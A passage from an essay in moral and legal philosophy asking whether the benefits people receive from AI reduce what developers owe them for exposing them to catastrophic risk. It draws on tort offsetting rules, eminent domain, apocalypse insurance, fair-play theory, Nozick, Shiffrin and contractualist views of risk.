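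Section 920 is being replaced. In May 2026, members of the American Law Institute approved the remedies volume of the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), and the institute expects the third series to eventually replace the second entirely. The official text has not yet been published, so for now the approved drafts represent the institute's position. Section 9 of the volume, which members approved in 2023, covers offsetting benefits.

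Encarnacion quotes section 9 from the 2022 draft, which says courts should generally reduce damages by the amount of any benefit the victim could not have received without the wrong. The draft does not require the benefit to serve the interest that was harmed. Instead, it lets a court refuse to subtract a benefit if subtracting it would be "inequitable or inappropriate", a wider exception than the old one. This rule would bring the user's payment back down towards $400 unless a judge found some reason not to subtract the value of the drafting help.

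The draft's comments give some possible reasons, and a few of them fit AI well. Courts should not charge people for benefits that others imposed on them, that they cannot easily turn into cash, and that they may not have wanted. A bar association in Puerto Rico unlawfully made its members buy life insurance, then argued that it owed them nothing because they had been covered. The court made it repay the premiums. People whose email or search engine now comes with AI features they never requested are in a similar position to those lawyers, but someone who chose a chatbot and pays for it is not.

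Courts may also ignore a benefit that the victim was already entitled to. When a city's construction work damaged someone's property, the defendants could not deduct the value of the better streets, sewers and lighting that the project was going to give him anyway. The farmer's vaccine might be an example if his government already owed it to him. The comments also mention the defendant's culpability. A prisoner who had killed another prisoner had to reimburse the government for the funeral. He argued that he had saved it far more in food and housing, but the court rejected the argument. Anyone who shares Häggström's view that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives will probably want to be just as strict with them.

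The abstainer is a different case because she has turned down benefits she could have had. Courts sometimes reduce damages for this. Marks distinguishes offsetting benefits, which the victim has actually received, from a failure to mitigate, which means unreasonably passing up an opportunity that the wrong created. For example, a dismissed employee who refuses a good job may recover less. A developer could argue that the abstainer is like that employee, but it seems reasonable to refuse to become a customer of a company you believe is endangering you. Reducing her damages for refusing would also give people a financial reason to support an activity they object to.

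### Special and general benefits

The word "special" in section 920 also appears in the law on compulsory purchase (eminent domain in the United States). If a council takes a strip of someone's garden for a road, the rest of her land may rise in value. The plot might become a corner site suitable for a shop, which is a *special* benefit to that owner. Or prices might rise across the town because the road makes it easier to reach, which is a *general* benefit. Porat and Posner report that, under the usual rule, courts subtract special benefits from the compensation but not general ones. The standard justification is fairness between neighbours. If the owner's payment fell because the town had become more valuable, she would be paying for something everybody else got without giving up any land.

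New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected the distinction in *Borough of Harvey Cedars v. Karan* (2013). The borough had taken part of a couple's beachfront to build a 22-foot dune against storms. The dune spoiled their view of the sea but protected their house. The trial judge would not let the jury consider the protection, because the rest of the community shared it, and the jury awarded $375,000. The Supreme Court held that compensation must take account of any increase in the remaining property's value that is reasonably calculable and not speculative, even if the neighbours benefit too. It ordered a new trial, and the couple later settled for $1.

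Most of AI's benefits are general in this sense. Nearly anyone with an internet connection can buy access to a chatbot, and cheaper vaccines or faster growth would reach people regardless of how much risk they had borne. An early shareholder's profit looks special. Cancer detection is harder to classify because many patients can use it, but those whose tumours it finds gain far more than the others. Under the traditional rule, very little of what ordinary people have received would count against their claims, while much more of it would under the New Jersey court's approach.

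The usual reason for ignoring general benefits is weak when applied to AI, though. Subtracting them from a landowner's compensation would charge the landowner for a road that neighbours enjoy without giving up anything. Hardly anybody enjoys AI without also bearing the risk, so subtracting its general benefits would not single out a few people in this way. The *Harvey Cedars* approach therefore seems the better guide to benefits that people already have.

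It would still exclude many benefits. The court would count only benefits that can be reasonably calculated, and the largest benefits that people expect from AI, such as much longer lives, are speculative. It also counted only what the dune did for the couple's own property. In *Penn Central* (1978), by contrast, the US Supreme Court considered benefits to a larger group. It refused to compensate the owners of Grand Central Terminal after New York prevented them from building above it, partly because preserving landmarks benefits all New Yorkers, including the owners. Porat and Posner observe that, although the Court spoke of mutual advantage, the owners got nothing because other people had gained. A distributor that treated humanity as one group could likewise deny the farmer a payment on the ground that AI had been good for people on average.

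### Apocalypse insurance

The discussion so far assumes that somebody can pay after the harm. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, proposed in 2023 that AI companies should instead have to buy "apocalypse insurance". He starts from the premise that letting people take huge risks with others' lives, and keep the gains while others bear the losses, amounts to theft.

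Ordinary liability insurance can solve a milder version of this problem. Suppose that each of a hundred people has a 1% chance of causing ten times as much damage as they could pay for. If everyone puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, the pool will on average cover the damage. This fails if the damage is human extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so could sell cover to even the most reckless company for almost nothing.

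Soares concludes that the company must pay everyone it puts at risk, and must pay them in advance. Strictly speaking, this is a price for taking the risk, not insurance. It works like the scheme that paid everyone under the flight paths 50 cents, except that the sums would be vastly larger and companies that took fewer risks would owe less. A company that took enormous risks might not be able to afford to continue.

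Subtracting benefits from these payments could remove that incentive. Porat and Posner illustrate the problem with a driver who can take either of two routes to the hospital. Both give the passenger a benefit of $80, but the busy route imposes an expected cost of $50 on pedestrians and the safe route imposes none. If the driver can deduct the passenger's benefit from what he owes, he pays nothing on either route and has no financial reason to choose the safe one. Similarly, suppose two AI companies each provide $6 billion of benefits, but the careful one owes $1 billion for the risk it imposes and the reckless one owes $5 billion. If they can deduct the benefits, neither pays anything. This seems to me the most serious practical objection to an offset, because it applies even if the benefits are real and went to the right people.

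Companies also charge for much of what they provide. Porat and Posner point out that a business that sells its benefits will take the harm into account if damages come out of its profits. An AI company that sells subscriptions already collects part of the value it creates and can pay for the risk from that income. Only the value that users get beyond what they pay could count as an offset.

Soares does allow developers to pay partly with a fraction of the value that their technology captures. Unlike an offset, this would give the farmer a share of the proceeds rather than count the vaccine he has already had as payment. But Soares sees two complications. The future that the companies would be sharing isn't really theirs to give. And if a safer competitor would have produced the same gains a little later, a company perhaps deserves credit only for the difference its own work makes.

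Paying people in future wealth creates another problem. A company might plan to keep 10% of the wealth from superintelligence and leave 90% to everyone else, then offer to keep only 9% when asked to pay for the risk. That extra 1% might be worth more than any premium an insurer could calculate, but nobody would have received anything yet, and the risk would be unchanged. If the catastrophe happened, the company would never have to pay. A payment meant to come before the catastrophe therefore has to consist largely of things people can use now.

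There is also no single price that everyone would accept. A poor person might take a modest sum for a small risk of death that a billionaire would refuse at any price, so requiring each person's agreement brings back the problem of paralysis. Soares offers the scheme as a statement of principle and doubts that the world could administer it. In practice he favours an internationally coordinated halt to AI development, which states would enforce.

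### Where the legal comparisons fail

Tort law has rules for reducing damages, but courts apply them only after finding the defendant liable. The American Law Institute describes its new volume as covering the relief available once liability is established. Courts can hold AI companies liable for particular wrongs, but none has found that developing advanced AI is wrongful in itself, so developers currently have no general legal debt to everyone they endanger from which benefits could be subtracted. The comparison with tort law can help someone who already thinks, on moral grounds, that a debt exists, but it can't show that there is one.

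The timing also differs, because the surgeon's patient and the dock owner had already suffered losses when the court added up their gains. The user has received her benefits, but the harm her claim concerns may never happen. The value of her claim for exposure depends on a probability on which experts differ enormously, so a precise figure for her benefits would not give a precise figure for what she is owed. With $600 of benefits, she would be owed $400 if the risk is valued at $1,000, nothing at $500, and $4,400 at $5,000.

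Compulsory purchase is closer in one respect, because a government owes compensation for taking land even though it has done nothing wrong. People exposed to AI risk could likewise be owed compensation for a lawful activity. But a government may take land only for a public use, and the owner can ask a court to decide what the land is worth. AI companies have exposed people to risk without having to show a public purpose, and the farmer has no court that could value either the danger to him or his vaccine.

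## The view that benefits leave the claim untouched

A court that subtracts a benefit from someone's damages assumes that the benefit belongs in the calculation. People who think AI's benefits leave risk claims untouched reject that assumption. They can agree that the user likes her chatbot and that a vaccine developed with AI's help may have saved the farmer's life, but still deny that developers may deduct either benefit from what they owe.

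### Benefits nobody asked for

Suppose you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. Some of them find a public address system and start a daily programme of entertainment, with a rota that gives everyone a day, including you. Each day somebody plays records, reads the news and tells funny stories. You sometimes open a window to listen, and you enjoy it. When your turn comes after 138 days, do you have to give up a day to run the system?

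Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, thinks you don't owe your neighbours a day of your time for a year of broadcasts you enjoyed. You may have known all along that the broadcasts weren't worth a day to you, and your neighbours can't make you owe them something by starting a scheme you enjoy. Another of his examples is closer to AI. If your favourite exercise is throwing books into people's houses, you can't then charge the householders for the books, even if they have nothing better to spend the money on. This is still true if the books land there as an unavoidable side effect of something you are doing. The farmer's vaccine may have reached him in much this way, as a by-product of work that companies did for paying customers.

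Nozick also denies that inheriting language and institutions from earlier generations gives people a general debt to society. Judge Alsup's appeal to the benefits of the industrial revolution is open to the same objection.

Nozick's target was the principle of *fair play*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955 and John Rawls developed in 1964. In Hart's version, people who restrict their own liberty to run a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit from it. Rawls added that the scheme must be just, benefit everyone involved, and need the cooperation of nearly all of them. He also required that a person have *accepted* the benefits before she owes anything.

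Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, thinks this last condition answers Nozick. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have received a benefit but haven't accepted it. Simmons contrasts this with the case of Jones, whose neighbours vote to dig a well. Jones refuses to take part, but once the well is finished he secretly takes water from it every night. Simmons thinks Jones owes his share of the work, even though he never consented to the scheme, because he went out of his way to get the benefit.

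On this account, people accept a benefit if they try to get it and succeed, or if they take it willingly and knowingly. Trying is easy to recognise when a benefit is *readily available*, meaning that anyone who doesn't want it can do without it. Other benefits are *open*, meaning that people can avoid them only by changing how they live. Simmons gives the example of police patrols, which are an open benefit because they protect everybody in the area. Having an officer watch your house while you are away is readily available, because you have to ask for it. To accept an open benefit, people must at least know that it comes from the scheme and think it worth what they must give in return.

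The user's chatbot is readily available, and she has accepted it. The farmer hasn't accepted his benefit, since he doesn't know that AI had any part in his vaccine. The translator's case is less clear, because he opens the program himself every morning but does so only because his clients no longer pay for much else.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, defends fair play differently, pointing out that Nozick's examples all involve goods of little value. Suppose instead that a small country introduces compulsory military service because the hostile neighbours surrounding it have announced that they will massacre its people. A man who stays at home because he would rather carry on with his business is a free rider, and it hardly matters whether he ever accepted the protection. Klosko thinks people can owe a contribution to such a scheme if it provides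 something everybody can be presumed to need, such as physical security, if the benefits are worth the cost, and if the scheme distributes the benefits and costs fairly.

This could make a vaccine count even if the farmer never asked for it, but it would not help much with chatbots. Klosko calls goods that people could do without *discretionary*, and he denies that a large enough bundle of them becomes indispensable. A company therefore can't argue that letter drafting, holiday planning and meeting summaries together amount to something like national defence. He does allow those who already provide essential goods to ask for contributions towards discretionary ones too, as governments do with roads. An AI company that supplied a country's vaccines might try to use this argument, but it would still have to show that the whole arrangement was fair.

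One of Klosko's examples closely resembles AI development. He imagines that scientists could produce enormous benefits, shared equally by everyone, by experimenting on unwilling people. He doubts that the benefits would justify this in ordinary times. But if a plague threatened to kill a large part of the population, and the experiments would probably stop it, he suggests that people might have to submit. A developer who relies on Klosko would probably need an emergency of that kind, not just a useful product, to claim that everyone is obligated to accept a catastrophic risk.

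### Owing a share and losing a complaint

Even if the user owes something under fair play, she hasn't necessarily lost her claim. Suppose 100 households split the $20,000 cost of Jones's well, so his share is $200. The water is worth $600 to him. While digging, his neighbours cracked his drains, and the repair will cost $1,000. He owes them $200 and they owe him $1,000, so they should pay him $800. The $600 doesn't affect this amount, because fair play makes him liable for a share of the costs, not for the value of the water he drank.

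Jones's neighbours can conclude that he has no complaint about his drains only if putting up with the damage was part of his share. Bearing a harm is sometimes part of a person's share. Klosko observes that soldiers who die in battle bear a far heavier burden than those with safe postings, yet all of them had to serve, provided the army assigned the postings fairly. A developer could similarly argue that living with the risk is everyone's contribution to AI. But an army assigns duties under rules whose fairness its members can question, and no rule assigned the risk of an AI catastrophe to the farmer. He also bears that risk already, so if fair play applies at all, he has made his contribution and may be able to ask those who have gained most to make theirs.

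Defenders of an offset have a better answer, which is that they are only measuring how much worse off the user is, not claiming that she is in debt. Suppose one of Nozick's flying books is worth $20 to a householder and smashes a lamp worth $50. The thrower can't bill her $20 for the book. But by Nozick's own definition, full compensation leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the throw, and $30 would do that. She may object that she is then paying for the book out of the money for her lamp, but the thrower can reply that her total loss is only $30. The argument about unrequested benefits rules out charging people for AI. It is much less clear that it also rules out deducting the benefits from compensation, at least if the benefit and the danger come from a single act.

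### Benefits already paid for

The user asked for her chatbot, so she can't complain that the company forced it on her, but she has paid for it. If the chatbot is worth $840 a year to her and her subscription costs $240, the company can count at most the $600 difference, which economists call her *consumer surplus*, against her claim.

People who use a free chatbot may still give the company something in return. If the company shows them advertisements, they give it their attention, and if it trains new models on their conversations, they give it data. The translator's corrections might be worth quite a lot to a company that trains translation systems on them, though he isn't paid separately for them. Attention and data are hard to value, but leaving them out would overstate how much people have received for nothing.

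On a stronger version of the argument, the company can't count the surplus either. A baker sells a loaf for $4 to a customer who would have paid $7, then backs his van into her car and does $100 of damage. He owes her the full $100, not $97. She paid the agreed price for the loaf, and the $3 she gained is hers. If he could deduct it, he would in effect have raised the price to $7, the most she was willing to pay. Similarly, if a developer subtracts $600 from the user's risk payment, she in effect pays $840 for the chatbot, which is all it is worth to her.

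The developer might reply that the loaf and the accident are unrelated, whereas an AI company may need the income from its chatbots to build the systems that create the risk. If selling chatbots and creating the risk are parts of one activity, the fair comparison is between the user's whole position now and her position if the company had never existed. Nozick's account of buying and selling gives this reply some support, because he holds that a buyer is better off than if the seller had nothing to do with her, so the surplus is a real gain. But in a parenthesis he sets aside sellers who supply something good to people they generally harm, and AI companies may be such sellers. The subscription set a price for the chatbot and didn't cover the risk, so neither side can say that the purchase settled the matter.

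Neither this argument nor the one about unrequested benefits prevents a company from counting a free chatbot against its users' claims if the chatbot has no advertisements and the company doesn't train on what people type. Users asked for that chatbot and didn't pay for it.

Nozick's discussion of pollution uses the example of noisy aircraft, which reduce the value of homes near an airport. He thinks the flights should continue only if they are worth more to the passengers than they cost the neighbours, and that it seems fairest for the airlines, and ultimately their passengers, to pay for the damage. The passengers' gains are a reason for them to compensate the neighbours, and don't reduce the amount they owe.

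Suppose that 100 people are exposed to a risk from AI, that each has a claim worth $100, and that 25 of them use AI. If the users bear the cost, each pays an extra $400 and receives $100 for being exposed. A user whose surplus was $600 still gains $300 overall, and each of the 75 non-users receives $100. Benefits then affect who pays, but they don't reduce what anyone is owed. Nozick was writing only about effects on property, so applying his proposal to a danger to life extends it.

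### Gold from the sky

In a 1999 article about the ethics of having children, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin described a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people on a nearby island. They are already comfortable, and he can't ask them first. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth millions of dollars, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and is far better off than before, but Shiffrin argues that he still has a complaint about the injury.

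Shiffrin contrasts this with rescue. If someone is unconscious and in danger of a much worse injury, a rescuer may break her arm to get her out. But it would be wrong to break her arm to give her a better memory, even if she would be pleased with it afterwards. Shiffrin calls a better memory a *pure benefit*, one that doesn't consist in preventing or removing a harm. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) later stated the general point as a presumption. Preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more, morally, than providing benefits of comparable size, and often more than providing larger ones.

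Help with writing letters is a pure benefit for most people, and so is much of what a richer economy would bring to those who are already comfortable. If Shiffrin is right, no number of small conveniences can justify developers in endangering the people who receive them.

Nozick made a similar point about fear. Imagine that a man tells you he may break your arm next month, and that if he does he will pay you $500 more than full compensation. You would consider yourself no worse off either way, yet you would probably spend the month jumping at noises. Nozick concludes that people can fear part of a package regardless of what they think of the whole. This may help explain why a useful chatbot doesn't reassure somebody who worries about catastrophe. Fear can't support everyone's claim, since the farmer isn't afraid of a danger he has never heard of, and Nozick allows that a low enough probability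 may remove the fear.

Medicine is the obvious difficulty with using Shiffrin's distinction here. A system that finds tumours early prevents harm, as does a vaccine, and the explanation of the user's blood test might too if it sends her to a doctor in time. These benefits are more like the rescue than the gold. A rescuer who breaks your arm to save your life generally owes you nothing for the arm, so on this reasoning medical benefits could reduce or even cancel a risk claim.

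But a rescue has to leave people in less danger. In the earlier example, the woman's cancer risk fell by 500 in a million, but she also faces a risk of 2,000 in a million from an AI catastrophe. Her overall risk has risen by 1,500 in a million, so she has not been rescued. AI could easily lower the overall risk for someone with a serious illness that it can cure. The rescuer also acts without permission because the patient is unconscious, whereas AI companies could ask at least some of the people they endanger.

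Poverty also makes the distinction between pure benefits and benefits that prevent harm awkward. An extra $100 a year is a pure benefit to a comfortable office worker, but it might keep the farmer's children from going hungry. If only benefits that prevent harm count against a claim, the same $100 reduces the farmer's claim and leaves the office worker's intact. Hayenhjelm raises a related worry about treating people as compensated whenever they are no worse off overall. On that view, if a victim is poor enough, almost anyone could make up for exploiting her by giving her food and shelter. Her objection suggests that even a benefit that prevents harm may not be the kind of thing that can offset a wrong.

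### Who keeps the gain

Nozick gives a reason to think that imposing a risk could be unfair even if the developer fully compensates people, leaving them exactly as well off as they would have been without it. Suppose the developer would pay up to $5,000 for permission to expose a woman to the risk, and she would accept $1,000 or more. If they negotiated, they would settle on a price between the two. If the developer instead imposes the risk and pays full compensation, she receives $1,000 and the developer keeps the whole $4,000 gain from the arrangement.

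Nozick says that nobody has produced a good reason why one party to an exchange should always get all the gain. He calls the price the two parties would have negotiated *market compensation*, and it is usually higher than full compensation. If they would have agreed on $3,000, and the woman has received $1,000 worth of benefits from AI, she is no worse off than before but is still $2,000 short of that price. Because the $1,000 counts towards the price, this argument supports a larger claim, but developers may still deduct benefits from it.

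A developer might object that the people exposed to the risk contribute nothing to its profit. Someone who sells a field gives the buyer something to use, but an AI company would presumably make the same profit if the farmer's village were empty. Nozick considers a similar distinction, between using something as a resource and damaging it as a side effect, and rejects it. A factory needs somewhere to put its smoke just as it needs coal, and both have a market price.

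Later in the same chapter, Nozick restricts the argument to exchanges he calls productive. A blackmailer's victim pays for silence he would have had anyway if the blackmailer didn't exist. Nozick therefore thinks the blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, such as the money a newspaper would have paid him. His examples suggest that a developer couldn't dismiss people who demand $3,000 for their permission as blackmailers. If your neighbour really wants to put up an ugly building, paying him to drop the plan is a productive exchange, and he may bargain over the price. It would be unproductive if he had invented the plan just to be paid for dropping it. The farmer wants to be safe for its own sake, and he didn't put himself in danger in order to charge for it.

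Market compensation is hard to set in practice. Nozick says the best way to discover it is to let the parties negotiate, and that any other method would be highly inaccurate. No company can negotiate with eight billion people, so the argument gives a distributor a reason to pay more than the bare minimum but no way to work out how much more. Giving people a share of profits may be the closest practical substitute, because their payments would rise with the developer's gain.

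Hayenhjelm makes a different objection, that full compensation can repair a loss without righting a wrong. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle and later buys him an identical one, Anderson has a bicycle again, but Olsson has done nothing to address the theft. He could even keep stealing bicycles and replacing them, as though paying a fee each time. Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can right a wrong, provided it expresses regret. Selling someone a chatbot at a profit doesn't express regret, so on her view the user's benefits can't right a wrong, whatever they are worth. This objection applies only if exposing people to the risk wronged them, which someone who thinks developers acted permissibly can deny.

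### Harm that nobody can repair

All these calculations also assume that money or benefits could make up for what people stand to lose. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) explores a principle for cases where that is false. She wanted a rule strict enough to prevent the kind of large-scale risks that have led to catastrophe, but not so strict that it would stop desirable progress. In one version of the principle, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy something of a whole kind. In the other, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is repairable in principle but would exceed what people could realistically repair.

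Human extinction is about as clear a case of the first version as possible. The second might cover a catastrophe that left survivors but wrecked most of the world's farms, hospitals and power stations. People know how to rebuild all of these, but perhaps could not do so all at once with most of the builders dead. Under either version, the size of the benefits people received beforehand would not matter, because benefits such as a year of cheap chatbot access would not help anyone recover from the loss. The principle leaves the user's claim intact, and it also implies the stronger conclusion that developers should not impose the risk in the first place, whether or not they pay.

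Nozick reaches a similar conclusion about injuries that cannot be compensated. A rule that allows an act only if the victim is compensated effectively forbids the act when no compensation is possible. He is less strict about risks of death, where he suggests that the next best thing might be to pay everyone who is exposed.

He also describes a way to turn a payment after death into money people can use while alive. Suppose the law entitled each victim's estate to $5 million. Someone with a 0.2% chance of dying could sell that entitlement to a company for up to $10,000, and the company would make its money back by collecting the payments owed to the estates of those who died. This might work quite well for ordinary accidents, but it would fail for extinction, since no company would buy an entitlement that nobody would be left to pay.

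This principle also faces the problem of paralysis, since almost any international flight has a tiny chance of starting a devastating pandemic. Hayenhjelm recognises that people making decisions about risk are uncertain about the facts and morality as well as the outcome, and she thinks reparability has some advantages in dealing with this uncertainty. It may be easier to tell whether a loss would be permanent than to estimate how likely it is.

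Aaronson points out that AI might avert other disasters. This raises a further problem for the principle, because refusing to build AI could then also leave people exposed to an irreparable loss. A defender of the principle can answer that failing to prevent a danger is different from imposing one, but this answer seems less persuasive as the danger from other sources grows.

*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) responds to the problem of paralysis by proposing that people have a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. It proposes that everyone also has a right, within certain limits, to do things that put others at risk. On an approach like this, a developer could cite AI's benefits as reasons for taking the risk, even if they don't count as compensation for it.

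## Whether permission to impose a risk settles what is owed for it

Someone with a good reason for imposing a risk may still owe something to the people who bear it. A householder under a flight path can't stop the aircraft, but the airline must pay her if debris comes through her roof. Similarly, AI's benefits might justify a developer's decision to impose a risk even though the developer still owes compensation. Contractualists have debated in detail whether imposing a risk can be justified and still require compensation, and they disagree mainly about how to treat a harm that may never happen.

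### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this test doesn't require that everyone would agree to a principle. The farmer therefore can't veto AI just because nobody asked him. He needs an objection that is strong enough compared with other people's objections.

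Endörfer explains the comparison with the case of Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Only individuals' own reasons count, so nobody may add the discomforts together. Bob would lose his life and each of the others only a little comfort, so killing him would be wrong even if there were ten billion of them.

Unlike Bob's death, most harms are uncertain. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses Johann Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving in full health and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection.

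Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar hold the *ex ante* view, on which a possible harm counts for less the less likely it is. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the paralysing vaccine has an expected value of 8 and the risky one 9.99. The risky vaccine is the better bet for every child, so no child could reasonably reject it. One could tell the parents of a child who died that the doctors had done what was best for that child, given what anyone knew at the time.

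Sophia Reibetanz and others hold the *ex post* view, on which the harm to a foreseeable victim counts in full. If the doctors choose the risky vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. That child will lose their whole life, and not knowing who the child is doesn't make the loss smaller. Nobody loses as much under the paralysing vaccine, so on this view the doctors should choose it.

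Many people will side with Frick, and his case resembles AI as its defenders describe it, because everyone who bears the risk also stands to benefit. Rüger replies with a case in which the ex ante view looks much worse. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you have to choose which ones he shoots at. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside, lowering the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both ex ante and ex post contractualists will tell you to spare her.

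Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Killing the person in that box gives every hostage an expected value of about 9.62, while disfiguring the others gives about 9.52, so the ex ante view now favours the killing. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make any difference to Zeta's protection, and this objection seems right.

The ex post view has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. Among the ten million people under Kumar's flight paths, the chance that debris injures at least one is about 99.995%. Because a stranger's injured arm matters more than any one passenger's holiday, the view seems to require grounding all the planes. Compensation can avoid this result, because a fully compensated victim no longer has the strongest objection.

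### What the airline owes Jeb

Jeb, the Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling debris, gains nothing from flying. On the ex ante view he still can't object to it, since a one-in-a-million chance of injury is a much smaller burden than giving up air travel would be for others. Kumar nevertheless attaches two conditions: the airlines must take due care, and anyone whom debris injures has a claim to compensation. On his view, the airlines may owe Jeb money even if they have done nothing wrong.

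On the ex ante view, the flights would be permissible even without Kumar's conditions, so it is not obvious why those conditions should follow. Endörfer explains this by comparing three rules: ban flying, allow it without compensation, or allow it with compensation. Jeb can't insist on the ban, but if compensation costs others little, he can reject the rule that allows flying without compensation, because paying victims improves his prospects and lets the passengers keep their flights.

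The same reasoning helps people who do benefit. Suppose air freight saves Jeb $20 a year on seed, so he is better off than he would be without aircraft. He would be better off still with cheap seed and a right to compensation, so he can object to a rule that gives him only the seed. The user can make the same objection about her chatbot. Developers can answer a demand to ban AI by showing that she is better off with it, but this doesn't answer a demand for compensation, because she would have the chatbot whether or not she was compensated. So even on the ex ante view, the more favorable of the two to developers, a benefit large enough to justify the risk doesn't show that they owe nothing more.

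What the ex ante view can't easily explain is why the money should go to Jeb. Before the accident, someone who is neutral about risk has no reason to prefer the scheme that pays only victims to the one that pays everybody 50 cents. Raise the 50 cents to a dollar and everyone at risk should prefer the dollar. Jeb then gets his dollar and nothing for his arm. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection* and considers several ways of escaping it:

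- *People have a duty to help Jeb anyway.* If that duty is generous enough to be worth about $500,000 to him, the ex post view can rely on it too and also permit flying, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty covers only bandages and a lift to the hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be.
- *A guarantee of compensation would relieve people's fear of being left with nothing.* Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, makes this point. But few people are that afraid of a one-in-a-million danger, and a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for the fear of those who are.
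- *Most people are averse to risk and would rather be insured.* Again, a larger certain payment should at some point win them over.
- *The airlines could pay both sums*, 50 cents to everyone and $500,000 to each victim. But a dollar for everyone and nothing for victims has the same expected value, so the problem comes back.

The appeal to risk aversion is stronger than it first looks. Endörfer gives $10,000 as an example of what might persuade a cautious person to give up the insurance. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the victims would cost $5 million. Each of the 100 million passengers would then pay $1,000 instead of five cents, and could reasonably object. But hardly anyone would need $10,000 to give up a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000. If $2 were enough, each passenger would pay 20 cents and have little to complain about, but Jeb would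 still receive only $2 despite losing his arm.

Another possible reply starts from a footnote in James (2012), *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. When a court considers a harm that has already happened, an ex ante contractualist can ask what people could reasonably expect others to do for the victim from then on. Once Jeb is lying in his field, his chance of losing an arm is no longer one in a million, and he has a new and much stronger claim. James is writing about victims of a wrong, though, and on Kumar's account Jeb has not been wronged. It is also unclear why Jeb's new claim should survive if he accepted the dollar as all he would get. Still, this reply seems more promising for the ex ante view than raising the advance payment.

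### People who benefit also pay

Cai argues that society may impose a risk only if it guarantees victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm. Everyone who benefits from the risk shares the duty to pay. Cai sees this as an argument for social insurance, since institutions create many of the dangers that people treat as ordinary bad luck.

Under this rule, people who benefit from an activity contribute to compensating its victims. Suppose 50 million people benefit from aviation and split the $5 million cost of compensating its victims equally, so each pays ten cents. If Jeb is one of them because of his cheap seed, he pays his ten cents and receives $500,000 for his arm. His $20 saving makes him liable for a contribution, but nobody subtracts it from his compensation. Under an AI scheme built this way, a user could owe a contribution and still receive full compensation if AI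 injured her.

The United States has had a scheme of roughly this kind for vaccines since 1988. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in a 1986 act, partly because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them can petition the US Court of Federal Claims without having to show that anyone was at fault. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government shows another cause. For other injuries, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine was the cause.

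The act provides for medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so every vaccinated person, or whoever pays for the vaccine, contributes. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the programme, the programme has paid out more than $5 billion since it began and, since 2006, has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed.

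Almost everybody who receives this compensation has also benefited from vaccination. A girl injured by a measles vaccine may be immune to measles because of the same dose, and she has grown up among vaccinated neighbours who were unlikely to infect her. The programme deducts some things from her compensation, such as medical costs that an insurer covers, but not the value of her immunity. People seem to find this natural, even though vaccination is one of the clearest cases of a risk worth imposing for everyone's benefit.

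The vaccine injury compensation programme supports full compensation for people whom AI injures. It gives less support to a claim for exposure alone, because the millions of people who are vaccinated without injury receive nothing for the risk they ran. The programme also depends on injuries being rare and independent. One person's reaction doesn't make another's more likely, and nearly all the people who fund the scheme are well when a victim needs the money.

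### When paying isn't enough

A promise to compensate doesn't make every risk permissible. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five rounds into a six-chambered revolver, aims at strangers' legs, pulls the trigger once, and pays in full for any injury. Contractualists of both kinds would condemn this because of how it treats people, whatever compensation the victims receive. Critics such as Häggström may see AI companies as similar to the shooter. But the comparison is less convincing for a developer that takes serious precautions and is trying to build something people need.

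Compensation may also cost so much that the people who would have to pay can reasonably prefer a ban. For some harms, including death, no payment can make up the victim's loss. In those cases, the ex post view can still permit a risk that prevents more deaths than it causes. If letting ambulances break traffic rules will kill one person and save two, the victim's claim balances the claim of one person saved, and the claim of the second decides in favour of letting them. Not all contractualists accept this tie-breaking. Those who do could count AI's medical benefits in its favour if AI is expected to save more lives than it takes, but they could not count help with letters.

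Endörfer concludes that an activity should not go ahead if people will foreseeably die for the sake of lesser benefits. This may mean that airlines should stop routing planes over houses, a demanding conclusion that Endörfer accepts.

### One disaster or many separate deaths

One hypothetical technology is a *shared gamble*, with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 99% chance of killing nobody. Another is a *lottery* that is certain to kill 80 million people chosen at random.

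| | Shared gamble | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that anybody dies | 1% | 100% |
| Survivors if the harm occurs | None | 7.92 billion |

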